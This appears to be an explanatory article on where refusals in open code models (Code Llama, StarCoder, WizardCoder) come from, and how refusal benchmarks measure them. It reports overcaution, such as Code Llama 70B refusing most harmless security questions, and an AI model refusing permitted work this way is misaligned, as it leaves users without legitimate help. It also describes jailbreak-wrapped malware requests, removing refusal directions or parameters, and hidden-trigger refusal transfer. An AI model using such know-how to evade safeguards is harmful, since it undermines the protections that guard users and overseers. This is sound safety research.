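# Which code language models inherited safety training from an aligned chat model

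## Aligned chat models, base models and where refusals come from

Code language models are neural networks that write and complete computer programs. Many are built from general-purpose language models, but the best-known open code models of 2023 and 2024 (Code Llama, StarCoder, WizardCoder and DeepSeek-Coder) were not built from a model trained to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for ransomware. The common claim that code models lost this training along the way is therefore wrong for these four. Meta built Code Llama on the version of Llama 2 that had only been trained to predict text. StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder were trained from scratch, and WizardCoder is StarCoder with further training on instructions. Some of these models do refuse harmful requests, but they did not inherit that behavior from an aligned chat model.

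A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and a *checkpoint* is a saved copy of them. When a developer trains a checkpoint further, it becomes the *parent* of a new model. A *base model* has only been trained to predict text or code. An *aligned chat model* has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. *Siblings* share a parent but are trained differently afterwards. Llama 2 Chat and Code Llama - Instruct both descend from the Llama 2 base model, and neither descends from the other.

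Published papers use these terms more loosely. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) calls an aligned chat model a "safety-aligned base model", using "base" to mean the starting model. A reader who takes "base" to mean the opposite of "chat" will get the ancestry wrong. The label "instruct" doesn't guarantee refusals either. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested two instruction-following models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. Qwen3-32B complied with 29% of them and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct with 54%.

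Refusing to write malware is also different from writing secure code, and only refusals matter here. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, complain that surveys of "code security" routinely mix the two. Refusal tests check whether a model declines a request for malicious software, while vulnerability tests check whether the code it writes for an innocent request contains exploitable bugs.

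### The training sequence

Pretraining comes first. The model starts from random weights, reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss:

L = − Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The loss favours refusing only where the text contains someone refusing.

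Continued pretraining changes the text but keeps the same loss, and the result is still a base model. For a code model, the new text is mostly source code. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a run of 500 billion tokens for the three smaller model sizes, with 85% code, 8% natural language about code and 7% ordinary prose.

The next stage is instruction tuning, which trains the model on pairs of requests and answers. Many developers then add preference training, which uses judgements about which of several answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then trains to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on ranked pairs of answers, without the second model. Developers usually teach refusals during instruction tuning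 and preference training, by including harmful requests in the data and marking a refusal as the right answer.

*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes continued pretraining, then instruction tuning, then RLHF as the conventional way to adapt an open model to a new language. *EstLLM* (2026) still uses these stages to build models for Estonian, with DPO at the end. Code models go through the same stages with code in place of the new language, though many stop before preference training.

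A developer can enter this sequence with random weights, somebody else's base model, or somebody else's finished chat model. Only the chat model already has safety training in its weights, and none of the four families named above started from one. A practical reason to avoid starting from a chat model is that further training can damage its chat ability. Huang and colleagues put a Llama 2 chat model through continued pretraining and fine-tuning in Traditional Chinese, and it lost some of its ability to hold a conversation. It scored 6.46 out of ten on an 80-question test graded by GPT-4. The base model scored 7.37 after the same training, with the chat ability added afterwards by arithmetic on the weights.

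### Where a refusal can come from

When people speak of lost safety, they mean safety training inherited through the *parent's weights*. The Chinese experiment shows that this inheritance is real, because it gave the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B the same further training on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text and then about 80,000 request-and-answer pairs. Asked about crimes and illegal activities, the descendant of the base model gave unsafe answers 37.5% of the time and the descendant of the chat model 14.5%. On insults the figures were 66% and 13%. On physical harm they were 1.5% and 2.5%, so the chat parent made no useful difference there. A good deal of safety training can therefore survive a change of language, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would survive Code Llama's 500 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many.

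Safety data can produce refusals in a model whose parent had no safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned the original LLaMA and Falcon base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones paired with safe answers. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the mix, were enough to make the models substantially safer. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

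Rozière and colleagues write that their instruction data lets Code Llama "inherit Llama 2's instruction following and safety properties". The word "inherit" can mislead here, because the inheritance they describe came through a dataset and involved no weights from Llama 2 Chat.

*Answers from an aligned model* are similar to safety data, and the two overlap, since GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers that Bianchi and colleagues used. Guardrails can also transfer by accident. Bianchi and colleagues point to models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. These models picked up some of ChatGPT's guardrails because the conversations contained its refusals. This is why Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, declines to explain how to kill someone.

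There is little evidence that any model tuned on ChatGPT's output must inherit some of its caution, including the many code models trained on machine-written programming exercises. Tang and Yen trained pairs of teacher models to be more or less willing to accept harm to people, had them answer ordinary science questions, and trained student models on the answers that were correct. The students' choices shifted. In one pairing, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided the harmful option in 59% of management scenarios, compared with 31% for the student of the harm-accepting teacher. But the students showed no consistent pattern on two benchmarks of harmful requests, which are the usual tests of refusal.

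*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its teacher models refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on text sampled from those teachers picked up little of this behavior, while students trained on the teachers' full token probabilities could pick up much more. For code models, this means one should look for actual refusals in the tuning data. Clean programming answers from a careful chatbot probably contain few.

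Learning harmless tasks from a teacher model may weaken a student's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this effect in aligned students, though its experiments did not include code.

*Merging* puts refusals in by arithmetic. Huang and colleagues subtract the weights of a base model from those of its chat version and call the difference a chat vector:

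chat vector = weights(chat model) − weights(base model)

Adding the vector to another model derived from the same base model gives it much of the chat model's behaviour. In the Chinese experiment, this cut the rate of unsafe answers about crime from 37.5% to 2.5%, well below the chat model's own rate.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use a weighted average instead. They fine-tune an aligned model on a task, code generation among them, and then blend the result with the original:

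merged weights = (1 − λ) × aligned weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the fine-tuning to keep. Fine-tuning alone made every model tested more compliant with harmful requests, and merging often brought compliance back close to its original level. Merging also makes a model's ancestry harder to trace, since a merged model can have an aligned chat model among its ancestors even if its main line of training never included one.

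A *default system prompt* is text that software places before the user's request. It can tell the model to decline certain things without changing any weights. DeepSeek-Coder's instruction model comes with a prompt of this sort. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), a fixed prefix of 1,011 tokens, with a system prompt and three worked examples, was enough to make base models behave much like aligned ones. Refusals that depend on a prompt can disappear when the same weights are run without it.

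The last source is the *pretraining corpus*. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many chatbot transcripts, including refusals, have appeared on the web, and a base model trained on them learns to continue them. Some developers now add refusals to the pretraining data on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset that turns harmful web pages, including pages about malware and hacking, into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models before any fine-tuning and found that a related method cut the success rate of attacks from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a second variant cut it to 1.0%.

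### Measuring a loss of safety

Safety erosion is a fall in the refusal rate from parent to child. Write R for the share of harmful requests that a model declines:

E = R(parent) − R(child)

A positive E means that the child refuses less than its parent. Both refusal rates must be measured with the same requests, prompt format and judge. Three invented cases, each with a code model that refuses 50% of harmful requests, show how much E depends on which model the code model is compared with.

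| Compared with | Its refusal rate | Code model's rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned parent | 80% | 50% | E = 30: a loss of 30 points |
| Base parent | 5% | 50% | E = −45: a gain of 45 points |
| Aligned sibling | 80% | 50% | A gap of 30 points, which shows no loss |

The aligned-parent and aligned-sibling cases give the same numbers, 80 and 50, which is how the mistake usually happens. Somebody tests a well-known chat model and a code model with a similar name, finds the code model 30 points worse, and reports that code training made it less safe. If the two are siblings, the code model never scored 80%. It may well have started at 5% and risen to 50%, in which case its makers added safety, though less than the chat model's makers did.

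The condition about requests is easy to break. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code requests, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and concluded that refusal rates from different collections measure different things. They also cite their own unpublished benchmark, in which thirteen code models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations ("explain how a keylogger works") but far fewer of the matching requests for working code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. A comparison that tested the parent on explanations and the child on code could therefore show a large "erosion" even if the two models were identical.

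Prompt format matters about as much. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the Llama 2 7B base model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged 68.6% of its answers harmful. When they forced each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share dropped to 2.1%, with no change to the weights.

Their figures also show why the judge has to stay the same. For Llama 2 Chat, the harmful share was zero and 96.1% of answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so counting harmful answers and counting refusals give nearly the same result. The two counts could differ for the base model, because the 31.4% of its answers that GPT-4 did not call harmful could be refusals, nonsense or the question repeated back. A judge that looks only for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" could also miss refusals that are worded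 differently. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the reasons for declining, without the boilerplate refusal, and safety held up about as well.

### Base models also refuse

The example of a base parent at 5% assumes that base models hardly refuse at all, as many researchers used to believe. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that "base models do not refuse harmful requests." If that is false, a code model with a base parent could have lost refusals after all.

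Some base models also refuse harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench to three base models and their chat versions: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

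The study also computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the models' average internal activity on harmless instructions from their average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activity raised their refusal rate above 88%. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals, and in the base models this worked even when the direction came from the chat versions. For Qwen and Gemma, chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism the base models already had.

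The results for LLaMA 1 were different. Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT appeared, so the text very likely contained no chatbot refusals. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but briefly and bluntly, without the long moralizing of Vicuna's refusals. When the researchers steered it with its own refusal direction, it often claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't comply. Removing the direction had little effect. Chat training appears to have added something new to this model, which fits what Bianchi and colleagues report about Vicuna and its ChatGPT conversations.

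The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that newer base models learned their chatbot-style refusals from chatbot text. Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which might explain its clumsy refusals, and that they tested only one model from before ChatGPT. Readers of the post added that Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, and that Alibaba included instruction data and machine-written text in the pretraining of Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the study. Newer base models may therefore not be comparable to older ones.

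A later check in the same discussion tested Pythia 12B, a base model with a public training corpus. The model refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain "User" and "Assistant" format. With Vicuna's system prompt added at the start, it refused all of them, often by claiming it wasn't able to help. The authors advise against relying on the exact rates.

Newer measurements also show that base models refuse some harmful queries, at rates that vary just as widely. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of harmful queries from another collection, BeaverTails. They traced the behaviour to less than 1% of each model's parameters. When they switched those parameters off, refusals almost disappeared, and the share of harmful requests the models complied with rose from 33–48% to around 90%.

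None of these are code models, and most of the requests were unrelated to code. Code models write harmful programs much more readily than harmful explanations, so a base model's refusal rate for malware could be well below 48%, though not necessarily zero.

Saying that safety was "never present" in a code model can therefore be true of safety training without being true of refusals. Nobody had trained the Llama 2 base model to refuse before Meta turned it into Code Llama, but it may have refused some harmful requests anyway. Suppose a base parent refuses 48% of harmful requests and the code model made from it refuses 20%. Then E is 28, and refusals did erode, though no developer had added them as a safeguard. If the code model instead refuses 50%, the gain is only 2 points, and the maker's safety data deserves much less credit than if the parent had refused 5% and the gain were 45 points.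 Measuring either the loss or the gain requires testing the parent.

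## Code Llama: a base-model parent and safety data made for Llama 2

Meta pretrained Code Llama's parent, the Llama 2 base model, on 2 trillion tokens, about 80 billion of them code. Rozière and colleagues call it a "foundation model" and bring in Llama 2 Chat only as a separate model to compare their results with. Starting from existing weights saved a lot of training. When they trained an identical 7B model from random weights on the same code-heavy data, it finished with the loss that Code Llama 7B had reached about halfway through. (A label such as 7B gives the number of weights in billions.)

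### Three branches from one base model

Meta released Code Llama in three variants. Plain Code Llama completes code, Code Llama - Python does the same after extra training on Python code, and Code Llama - Instruct answers requests.

| Model | Starting weights | Further training | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, 13B, 34B | Llama 2 base | 500 billion tokens, mostly code | None |
| Code Llama 70B | Llama 2 70B base | 1 trillion tokens, mostly code | None |
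| Code Llama - Python | Llama 2 base after the code stage | 100 billion tokens, 75% Python | None |
| Code Llama - Instruct 7B, 13B, 34B | Code Llama of the same size | About 5 billion tokens, mostly instruction data | Yes |
| Code Llama - Instruct 70B | Code Llama - Python 70B | Instruction data | Yes |

Most of these models also had a short stage of training on long sequences, which again taught them only to predict text.

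The 70B models came out months after the others and were trained on twice as much code. Unlike the other Instruct models, the 70B Instruct model started from Code Llama - Python 70B, which wrote slightly better code on average than the plain 70B. The 70B Instruct model therefore had by far the most code training of any Instruct model between the Llama 2 base weights and its first safety example.

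Only the Instruct models had safety training. If plain Code Llama or Code Llama - Python refuses a request, the refusal must come from the pretraining text. Developers who tune Code Llama - Python on their own instructions therefore start from a model without safety training. Some later WizardCoder models were built this way.

### The safety data behind the word "inherit"

The instruction stage used about 5 billion tokens, 1% of the number used in the code stage for the smaller models. The data came from three sources, one of which included the safety training data.

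That source was the "RLHF V5" version of a private dataset that Meta had collected for Llama 2. It holds thousands of examples for ordinary supervised training and millions from rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and the one a reward model scores highest becomes a training example. Each example is a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the set covers both helpfulness and safety.

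*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta began the safety work by gathering adversarial prompts, which try to provoke a harmful answer, and safe answers to them. Meta mixed these examples into the general instruction tuning. It then trained a separate reward model to score safety and collected harder adversarial prompts. It used these for more rejection sampling and for PPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights directly to raise its score.

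The last step was context distillation. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a prompt, saved the safer answer that resulted, and trained the model to give that answer without the sentence. Meta used the safety reward model to decide whether to apply this technique for each example.

The second source was a set of about 14,000 programming exercises, which Meta made because RLHF V5 contained few coding tasks. Meta used Llama 2 70B to generate 62,000 interview-style questions and removed duplicates, leaving about 52,000. For each question, Code Llama 7B generated tests and ten solutions in Python. Meta ran the tests and kept the first solution that passed, if there was one, so the right response to every programming request in the set is a program.

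The third source was rehearsal data, a small amount of the earlier training text (6% code and 2% ordinary prose) included to keep the model from losing what it had already learned.

The claim that Code Llama can "inherit" Llama 2's safety properties is based on its training with a dataset called RLHF V5. Many of the answers in that dataset came from Llama 2 models that were still undergoing safety training, and Code Llama learned to imitate those answers. Later in the paper, Rozière and colleagues write that they "somewhat distillate Llama 2-Chat", which is a better description because distillation means training one model on another's output.

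PPO's changes to the weights of Llama 2 Chat could reach Code Llama only if they were reflected in the dataset's saved answers. Rozière and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning on Code Llama itself.

Longer instruction tuning also tended to make the models worse at programming, because the data prioritized safety. The 34B model's share of solved problems on HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, fell from 48.8% before instruction tuning to 41.5% after it. Rozière and colleagues suggest that following instructions and "being overly safe" can lower such scores. This gave Meta a reason to keep instruction tuning short, which may be part of why Code Llama - Instruct refused less than Llama 2 Chat.

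### Meta's own safety tests

Meta tested the models on two benchmarks that bear on safety in general. ToxiGen uses sentences about 13 minority groups and counts how often a classifier finds the model's continuation toxic. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. These are the results for the 34B models:

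| Model | Toxic output on ToxiGen | Truthful and informative on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 21.19% | 43.45% |
| Code Llama | 17.62% | 34.64% |
| Code Llama - Instruct | 0.00% | 47.37% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.02% | 67.20% |

The instruction stage eliminated toxic output, which puts Code Llama - Instruct level with Llama 2 Chat on toxicity. It also raised truthfulness by about 13 points, but the model still scored almost 20 points below Llama 2 Chat.

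Unlike most published comparisons, this one includes the parent model, so the 20-point gap in TruthfulQA scores between Llama 2 Chat and Code Llama can be broken down. Code training alone lowered the score from 43.45% to 34.64%, so about 9 points, a little under half of the gap, were lost from parent to child. The other 11 points arose because instruction tuning raised Llama 2 Chat's score by 24 points and Code Llama's by only 13. Code training also lowered the scores of the 7B and 13B models, by 7 and 9 points.

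Code training did not cause a similar loss on toxicity, which fell at 13B and 34B and rose by only about one point at 7B. Since code training can damage one safety-related trait without damaging another, neither result predicts how it affects refusals.

Neither benchmark contains a request for malware. Meta tested such requests in three red-team exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. The 25 participants were Meta employees, including specialists in malware development and offensive security. The model refused to help write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It did write a script to encrypt every file in the user's home directory, which is a large part of what ransomware does. Rozière and colleagues call the request for this script a "dual intent" prompt. People have good reasons to encrypt their own files, so it is hard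 to say that the model should have refused.

Meta also used Llama 2 70B's safety reward model to score answers to the red team's requests for malicious code. Code Llama's answers tended to get safer scores than those of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). This is weak evidence, because Meta had used a safety reward model to choose training answers for Llama 2, and Code Llama had then learned from answers chosen this way. Code Llama was therefore likely to score well on this test.

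### RMCBench: Code Llama beside Llama 2 Chat

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed comparison of refusals. It tested 11 models on 473 prompts written using 392 malware-related GitHub repositories.

Of these prompts, 282 are text-to-code, meaning the model has to write a program from a description in words. They come in three levels. Level 1 uses an openly malicious term such as "flood attack". Level 2 describes what the program does without using such terms, for example sending a target enough traffic to use up its bandwidth. Level 3 wraps a Level 2 request in a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to break its rules. The other 191 prompts are code-to-code. The model receives actual malware and has to fill in a missing part or translate the code into another programming language.

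GPT-4 labelled each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear, and the refusal rate is the share of answers labelled as refusals. Chen and colleagues checked 269 of these labels by hand. GPT-4 caught all 60 true refusals in the sample but also labelled five other answers as refusals, so the rates may be slightly too high. This is more checking than is usual in the field. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen collections in their review, including RMCBench, reports a standard statistic for how well raters agree on what counts as a refusal.

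Chen and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so the models they call CodeLlama-13B and Llama-2-13B are Code Llama - Instruct and Llama 2 Chat.

| Type of request | Prompts | Code Llama - Instruct 13B refused | Llama 2 Chat 13B refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: malicious terms | 80 | 78.75% | 88.75% |
| Level 2: function only | 102 | 18.63% | 69.61% |
| Level 3: jailbreak | 100 | 55.00% | 52.00% |
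| **All text-to-code** | 282 | 48.58% | 68.79% |
| Completing malware | 100 | 7.00% | 28.00% |
| Translating malware | 91 | 1.10% | 9.89% |
| **All code-to-code** | 191 | 4.19% | 19.37% |

The 20-point gap in text-to-code comes almost entirely from Level 2. Llama 2 Chat refused 57 more of the 282 prompts than Code Llama did, and 52 of those were at Level 2. With jailbreaks, Code Llama did slightly better. The red team had found the same weakness. Code Llama refuses to write malware when the request names it, but often writes it when the request only describes it. The training data may explain this, though that is a guess that RMCBench can't confirm. RLHF V5 had few coding tasks, so the model saw few refusals of requests that looked like ordinary programming, and the 14,000 exercises taught it to answer such requests with code.

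RMCBench also has no harmless requests, so Llama 2 Chat may have recognised more of the malware, or it may simply refuse more of everything. The second is a serious possibility, since Rozière and colleagues mention reports of exaggerated refusals after Llama 2's release.

### Why the gap is not erosion

Over all 473 prompts, Llama 2 Chat refused 48.84% and Code Llama - Instruct refused 30.66%. Chen and colleagues infer from these results that after fine-tuning on code, resistance to malicious requests "does not necessarily improve but even decreases".

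That would follow if Llama 2 Chat were an earlier stage of Code Llama. But the two are siblings, and the gap between siblings is a difference between two changes from the same starting point. Write B for the refusal rate of the Llama 2 13B base model on the text-to-code prompts:

68.79 − 48.58 = (68.79 − B) − (48.58 − B) = 20.21

B cancels out, so the gap is 20.21 points whatever the parent does. Erosion depends on B:

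E = B − 48.58

Chen and colleagues did not test the base model, so their results are consistent with either a low or a high refusal rate for it. If the base model refuses 5% of the prompts, E is about −44 and Code Llama - Instruct refuses far more than its parent. If it refuses 60%, E is about 11 and some refusals have disappeared. The true rate seems more likely to be near 5%, because Llama 2 had no safety training before the split, but some base models do refuse many prompts.

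Code Llama was trained on its safety data after its 500 billion tokens of code, so the usual explanation, that code training erased the safety training, can't apply. Code training could still have removed any refusals the base model had picked up from its pretraining text, or made the model learn less from the safety data. The TruthfulQA scores are at least compatible with the second possibility, since Code Llama gained less from instruction tuning than Llama 2 did.

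Other results from the same test suggest that the choice of instruction data affects refusal rates more than code training does. Tulu 2 13B, a general-purpose assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, also started from the Llama 2 13B base weights but did not get Code Llama's 500 billion tokens of code. It refused 4.26% of the text-to-code prompts and 1.05% of the code-to-code prompts, far below Code Llama - Instruct. Version 1.5 of DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a specialist code model, came second overall. If heavy code training were the main cause of low refusal rates, we would expect the opposite pattern.

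Isolating the effect of code training would require training the Llama 2 base model on the same 5 billion tokens of instruction data that Code Llama - Instruct received. The two models would then differ only in the code stage, so any gap between them would be the effect of code. Llama 2 Chat can't replace that model in the comparison because it was also trained with PPO, on a different mix of data, and without the 14,000 programming exercises.

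The RMCBench figures can still help someone choose between the two finished models. A company that replaces Llama 2 Chat 13B with Code Llama - Instruct 13B can expect fewer refusals, particularly of malware requests that avoid obviously malicious words. It can't rely on either model to refuse when a user pastes in existing malware and asks for help with it.

### CyberSecEval and the effect of coding skill

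Meta had found a similar gap a few months earlier. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families on 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. There were 100 requests for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Security engineers wrote sentence fragments, a program combined them in every possible way, and Llama 2 70B Chat rewrote the results to make them more varied.

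On average, the models complied with 52% of the requests. The Code Llama models complied more often than the Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggest this is because Code Llama is better at coding and may have received "less safety conditioning".

The first explanation depends largely on how the scoring works. A program first looks for phrases that signal a refusal. If it finds none, Llama 2 70B Chat describes what the answer would mean for an attack, and Code Llama 13B judges whether the answer would help an attacker. Only answers judged helpful count as harmful. In a hand check of 465 answers, 94% of those the method flagged were harmful, and it caught 84% of all the harmful ones.

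But CyberSecEval also counts a model as safe when it agrees to write an attack and produces something useless. Llama 2 was much worse at programming than Code Llama. At 13B, the Llama 2 base model solved 20.1% of HumanEval problems on the first try, and plain Code Llama solved 36.0%. Two models with that difference in skill could get quite different CyberSecEval scores even if they refused equally often. CyberSecEval is therefore a weaker measure of refusals than RMCBench, which counts even a poor attempt at malware as harmful if it is relevant to the request.

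The second explanation fits Code Llama's history well. The short instruction stage suggests that Code Llama received less safety training than its sibling, rather than losing any. Bhatt and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, and their test can't separate the effect of less safety training from the effect of coding skill.

### The 70B model refuses the most

Code Llama - Instruct 70B refuses more than any other model in its family, even though it was trained on twice as much code as the smaller models and then went through a Python stage. If more code training meant fewer refusals, it should refuse the least.

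Meta repeated the cyberattack test with newer models in March and April 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Code Llama models still complied more often than general-purpose ones, except for the 70B Instruct model, whose non-compliance rate was close to that of the other leading models of the time.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) found the same thing with different requests in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*. They wrote 320 requests for malware, disguised each one with 11 kinds of jailbreak, and gave the resulting 3,520 prompts to 29 models. The 70B Instruct model refused 76.86% of these prompts and the 7B version 48.37%, averaged over three judges. The exact rates are somewhat doubtful, because the judges also recorded many "refusals" from StarCoder, a model with no safety training, and some of those were probably incoherent answers. Incoherence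 is less likely to explain the 70B model's high rate, since that model is the best at programming in the Code Llama family.

Li and colleagues credit the RLHF V5 data for the 70B model's strong refusals. The dataset probably did teach the model to refuse, but it can't explain why the 70B model refuses so much more than the 7B model, which was also trained on it. Size may account for some of the difference. In RMCBench, Llama 2 Chat 13B refused 48.84% of all prompts and the 7B version refused 38.27%. Meta also trained the 70B model months later, using what Rozière and colleagues call "roughly the same methods", so the instruction stage may have changed.

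However, the 70B model often failed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The 2024 test included a set of borderline requests, which are harmless questions about security that look suspicious. Code Llama 70B refused 70% of them, while several other models refused fewer than 15%. Some of its success at refusing attackers therefore comes from a tendency to refuse security questions in general.

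## StarCoder and WizardCoder: instruction tuning with no aligned parent

Unlike Code Llama, StarCoder has no related model with safety training. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, trained it from random weights on material from GitHub. WizardCoder, the best-known model built on StarCoder, was further trained on about 78,000 programming exercises, most of them written by the model behind ChatGPT. In one published test, WizardCoder appears to refuse less than half as often as StarCoder, but most of that difference probably comes from how the test scores nonsensical responses.

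### StarCoder: trained on GitHub, never trained to refuse

*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages of training. The first trained StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens of source code in more than 80 programming languages, along with GitHub issues (discussions of bugs and requests), records of code changes, and notebooks. The second trained that model on 35 billion more tokens, all Python, to produce StarCoder. Both stages taught the model only to predict text, and BigCode did no instruction tuning or preference training.

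StarCoder is also unlikely to have picked up chatbot refusals by accident, as newer base models may have done. *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), a transparency report from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), dates the GitHub repositories in StarCoder's training data to between January 2015 and March 2022. ChatGPT came out eight months later. The training data may still contain a few refusals written by people, since people argue in GitHub issues, and LLaMA 1 refused some harmful requests even though its training text also predates ChatGPT. StarCoder's true refusal rate may therefore not be exactly zero.

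To guard against malware, BigCode removed 654 dataset files that a scanner had flagged as unsafe, and its license forbids using StarCoder to create or spread malware, including ransomware. Neither step trained the model to refuse. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues warn that StarCoder "might be able to generate malware" and advise anyone who deploys it to consider adding a safety layer. Stanford CRFM gave BigCode no points for describing mitigations, noting "No model-level mitigations disclosed".

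StarCoder isn't designed to take instructions either. BigCode warns on the model card that StarCoder is "not an instruction model" and that a command such as "Write a function that computes the square root" doesn't work well. Users can get better results by putting a long prompt of sample conversations before their question. Hugging Face's *Creating a Coding Assistant with StarCoder* calls it somewhat surprising that this works.

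The prompt describes an assistant that is helpful, polite and honest, and that "doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful". In the sample conversations, the assistant declines only one question, whether it would rather have pizza or a burger for lunch, because it only provides technical support. So the prompt gives StarCoder no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request.

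### WizardCoder's recipe

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, turned StarCoder into a model that follows instructions. They started from Code Alpaca, a public set of about 20,000 programming tasks with answers, and used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to make the tasks harder:

1. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo a task and asked it to increase the difficulty "a bit" in one of five ways: add a constraint, replace a common requirement with a rarer one, require more reasoning steps, include faulty code as a distraction, or set stricter limits on time or memory.
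2. They had gpt-3.5-turbo answer the new task.
3. They added the new tasks and answers to all the earlier ones, fine-tuned the code model on the whole collection, and tested it on separate programming problems.
4. They repeated the process until the test score fell. The best score came after three rounds.

The original set contains 20,000 items and the three rounds contain 18,800, 19,700 and 19,300, for a total of about 78,000. Fine-tuning took 200 steps of 512 examples each, or roughly 1.3 passes through the data. This training raised StarCoder's HumanEval score from 33.6% to 57.3%. Luo and colleagues also applied it to Code Llama - Python 34B, whose score rose from 53.7% to 71.5%.

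The WizardCoder name now covers models with three different kinds of parent:

| Model | Starting weights | Safety training in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 15B | StarCoder | None |
| WizardCoder-Python 34B | Code Llama - Python 34B | None |
| WizardCoder-Python 7B and 13B | Probably Code Llama - Python of the same size | None |
| WizardCoder 33B V1.1 | DeepSeek-Coder 33B base | None |

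The 33B model's parent is the easiest to misidentify, because DeepSeek released both a base model and an instruction-tuned model of that size. The model card, WizardLM's *WizardCoder* (2024), states that V1.1 was "trained from deepseek-coder-33b-base". For the 7B and 13B models, the evidence for their parent model is their names and the Llama 2 license the card lists.

The WizardCoder-Python models had no safety training to lose either, because Meta used its safety data only for Code Llama - Instruct.

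### Did gpt-3.5-turbo pass on any refusals?

Because gpt-3.5-turbo was an aligned chat model, WizardCoder could in principle have inherited refusals through its data, but only if some of the 78,000 answers were refusals.

The five methods make tasks harder without making them more harmful, and the sample tasks that Luo and colleagues published contain nothing for gpt-3.5-turbo to refuse. One begins as a database query for all products in the category "clothes" and, after three rounds, becomes a query for clothes that are red or blue, cost between 100 and 500, and are not made by Nike, with the newest first. The other two samples involve recognizing handwritten digits and keeping a database of students.

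The training data may still contain a few refusals. ChatGPT may have declined some of the 20,000 original tasks because they sounded suspicious, and it also declines tasks for reasons unrelated to safety, such as needing live data it can't look up. Luo and colleagues filtered their data for overlap with the test problems, but they don't describe any safety data or a filter for refusals.

WizardCoder's training data probably contained too few refusals to matter. To match the 3% share of safety examples that worked for Bianchi and colleagues, it would need more than 2,300 refusals, all in reply to programming exercises. Given Tang and Yen's results, the harmless answers are unlikely to have made up for that. WizardCoder therefore probably learned little or nothing about refusing from its teacher.

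The question would be fairly easy to test. Luo and colleagues also trained versions of WizardCoder on tasks rewritten by GPT-4 and by Code Llama - Instruct 34B. These versions had the same parent and original tasks but different teachers, so a difference in their refusal rates would suggest that a teacher's tendency to refuse carries over to the trained model. Luo and colleagues compared only their programming scores.

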